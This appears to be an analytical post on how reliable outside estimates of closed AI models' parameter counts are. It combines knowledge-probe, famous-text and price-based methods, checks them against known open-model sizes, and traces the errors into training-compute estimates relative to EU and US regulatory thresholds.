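Suppose two methods can each estimate a model's size to within a factor of 3, and their errors are independent. The usual way to combine them is to take the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The result is good to within a factor of

3^√((1 + r) ÷ 2),

where r is the correlation between the errors. With independent errors, r is 0 and the factor is about 2.2. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 2.6. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the factor is still 3 and the second estimate has added nothing.

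Li suggests combining his test with estimates based on price and speed. This is sensible because many of the test's errors come from refusals and training data, while many of the errors in price and speed estimates come from hardware and profit margins. For GPT-4o, Erdil estimated 200 billion parameters to within a factor of 2, though a factor of 3 is more realistic. The revised test gives 390 billion, within a factor of 3.2. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives about 270 billion, with a range of 120 to 610 billion. If the errors are independent, this range is narrower than either estimate's range alone.

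Many pairs of estimates share an input. Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o started from GPT-4's leaked size, so it can't confirm the leak. Li and Nikolić used different questions, but both calibrated their tests on open models, including several of the same ones. Both also assumed that developers of closed models train them in a similar way. If that assumption is wrong, both tests could be wrong in the same direction.

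SemiAnalysis published a leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. Three years later, the results table in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* listed the same figure without a source, in the same column as the known sizes of open models. Li didn't use the figure to calibrate his test, but anyone who cited his table as a second source for GPT-4's size would in effect be citing the leak again.

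Wide ranges also make agreement easy. One forum commenter noted that his guess of 2 trillion parameters for the GPT-5 series was within Li's original 90% range for all eight models he had considered. Any guess from 1.4 to 3.1 trillion would also have fallen within all eight ranges.

A lower bound can rule out part of an estimate's range, though the two can't be averaged. The revised test puts Claude Haiku 4.5 at 28 billion parameters, with a range from 9 to 88 billion, while Nikolić's lower bound is 49 billion. If both the range and the bound are valid, Haiku has between 49 and 88 billion parameters. For Opus 4.6, his bound of 433 billion is below the bottom of the revised range, so it doesn't narrow that range.

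### Checking estimates against known sizes

The best test of the estimates would be for a developer to reveal a closed model's size after outsiders had estimated it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't done this for any of their leading recent models. The closest substitute is Musk's statement that Grok 4.20, made by the company he runs, has 0.5 trillion parameters.

According to Benjamin and Lawrence, Li's first version estimated 540 billion parameters for Grok 4.20 with reasoning on, but only 110 billion with reasoning off. The scores in the revised paper imply 460 billion with reasoning and 690 billion without it. Three of these four estimates are within 40% of Musk's figure, but the 110 billion estimate is too low by a factor of nearly five. Without Musk's post, nobody would have known which estimate to believe.

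Two other models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, also allow a fairly blind check, because Li's table doesn't give their sizes. Nikolić lists them at 670 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Li's formula gives about 150 billion and 300 billion, so both true sizes are above the 90% range. Both models declined to answer many of the harder questions.

The revised results also include 44 entries for open models of known size with at least 100 billion parameters, counting some models twice because Li tested them with and without reasoning. The estimates compare with the true sizes as follows:

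| Error | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 | 28 | 64% |
| Within a factor of 3 | 33 | 75% |
| Within a factor of 10 | 41 | 93% |

These shares are a better guide to the test's accuracy for large closed models than the 86% within a factor of 3 that Li reports for his calibration set, because that set includes many small models and leaves out some of the worst failures. The shares are still slightly optimistic, since Li fitted his formula to most of the models they cover.

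### How far to trust each kind of claim

Order-of-magnitude claims deserve the most confidence, especially claims that a model is at least a certain size. The three estimates that were wrong by more than a factor of 10 were all too low. MiniMax-M1, for example, has 456 billion parameters but was estimated to have 16 billion. The largest overestimate among the 44 entries was 5.4-fold, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If GPT-5.5's estimate of 4.7 trillion were too high by the same factor, the model would still have about 870 billion parameters, so it is very unlikely to be a small model that OpenAI has trained unusually well. The upper limit is much less certain, because no open model in the calibration set has more than 1.6 trillion parameters.

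Size rankings of one developer's models from the same generation are also fairly reliable. The revised test correctly ordered all five Gemma 3 models, all six Qwen3.5 models and all three Nemotron 3 models within each family. Most of these differ a lot in size, but the test also correctly ranked Qwen3.5 27B below the 35-billion-parameter version. However, the smaller of DeepSeek's V4 models ranked above the larger when both had reasoning turned off.

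The two memory tests make it possible to check rankings of closed models too. With reasoning off, they give these sizes:

| Model | Obscure facts, revised | Famous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion | 866 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 760 billion | 563 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 billion | 99 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 163 billion |
| GPT-4o | 390 billion | 139 billion |
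| GPT-5.4 mini | 340 billion | 21 billion |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 245 billion | 17 billion |

Both tests rank Anthropic's three models in the same order, and OpenAI's four as well. But their results conflict when models are compared across the two companies. The test of obscure facts suggests that GPT-5.4 mini is 12 times as large as Claude Haiku 4.5, while the test of famous texts suggests that Haiku is nearly five times as large as GPT-5.4 mini. Averaging the two results for GPT-5.4 mini would give 84 billion parameters, which neither test supports.

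Haiku refused about four in five of the tier 5 questions, which makes it look small on obscure facts and explains part of the gap. OpenAI may also train on fewer copies of famous books, or train its models not to recite them. Nikolić's formula tends to underestimate the size of mixture-of-experts models, but its worst underestimate among his open models was about fivefold, so that tendency alone wouldn't explain a 16-fold gap.

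Rankings across developers therefore deserve little confidence unless the gap is very large. Open models show the same problem. A commenter on *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* asked whether Chinese models, which many people believe rely more on distillation, would get different estimates from Western models of similar size. At least one pair does, though one pair isn't enough to show that distillation is the reason. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B gets an estimate of 55 billion parameters, while Google's slightly larger Gemma 4 31B gets 27 billion.

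Claims that a model grew from one version to the next are also weak. Several developers have released new versions of open models without changing their size much, so any large change in the estimate is an error:

| Versions | True size | Estimates in order of release |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | 355 to 358 billion | 479 billion, 1.0 trillion, 1.1 trillion |
| Llama 3, 3.1, 3.3 (70B) | 71 billion | 116, 58 and 113 billion |
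| DeepSeek-V3, V3.1, V3.2 | about 671 billion | 642, 152 and 422 billion |

Someone who didn't know the actual sizes would have concluded that GLM had doubled and that DeepSeek had cut its model by three quarters. The estimated growth from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is 4.4-fold, only slightly more than DeepSeek's false fourfold drop.

The detailed scores make growth more plausible in OpenAI's case. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused about 60% of the tier 5 questions, which is enough to explain its lower score. GPT-5.4 got 72% on tier 5 and gave wrong answers to 14%, so it refused at most 14%. If it had answered all of those correctly, it would have scored 86%, still below GPT-5.5's 95%. On tier 6 the same calculation gives at most 58%, compared with 67% for GPT-5.5. Fewer refusals therefore can't explain the whole increase, so GPT-5.5 must store more of these facts. OpenAI could have achieved this with a larger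 model, better or more varied training data, or both.

Exact counts deserve no confidence unless the developer discloses them or releases the weights. The evidence does not support the second digit of an estimate like 9.7 trillion, and arguably not the first either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* now claims in its abstract to recover only the order of magnitude and relative rankings. Fitting the formula only to mixture-of-experts models would raise the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 4.7 to 5.5 trillion, and Li found no evidence that either version is more accurate.

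### What the errors do to training compute

Training compute is about 6 × active parameters × training tokens. If the active parameters and the tokens are each uncertain by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the compute is uncertain by a factor of

3^√2 ≈ 4.7.

A central estimate of 10^26 FLOP then has a range of about 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, all of which is above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The California and New York thresholds are 10^26, the same as the central estimate, so the estimate can't show whether the model exceeds them.

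GPT-5.5 shows what this means in practice. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tokens it was trained on, but suppose the number was 100 trillion. Suppose also that the model has 24 total parameters for each active one, about the middle of the range for the large open models. The three estimates of its size then give:

| Estimate of GPT-5.5's size | Active parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
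| 1.5 trillion (critics' correction) | 62 billion | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 4.7 trillion (revised) | 196 billion | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 9.7 trillion (first version) | 404 billion | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

All three are above the EU threshold, but they fall on both sides of the American one. They all assume an exact token count, which outsiders don't have.

Errors in the estimates of model size and training tokens may not be independent. An outsider who doesn't know the token count might assume a fixed number of tokens per active parameter. A size estimate that is three times too high then makes the token count three times too high as well, and the compute estimate nine times too high. If the size estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, a central estimate of 10^26 FLOP would have a range from about 1.1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^26, and the low end would barely exceed the EU threshold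 of 10^25 FLOP.

By contrast, an error in the active parameter count does not affect a compute estimate that starts from hardware. An outsider estimates the compute from the chips and the length of the training run, then divides it by the active parameters to get the number of training tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens again cancels the error, so the accuracy of the compute estimate depends only on the hardware figures.

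The formula leaves out reinforcement learning and other later training, so showing that a model exceeds a threshold is easier than showing that it stays below one. With an error factor of 4.7, an outsider would need a central estimate of at least 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP to be fairly sure that a model exceeds the American threshold. Nesov's figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest training runs of 2026 would be enough, but only for a model that outsiders could link to one of those runs.
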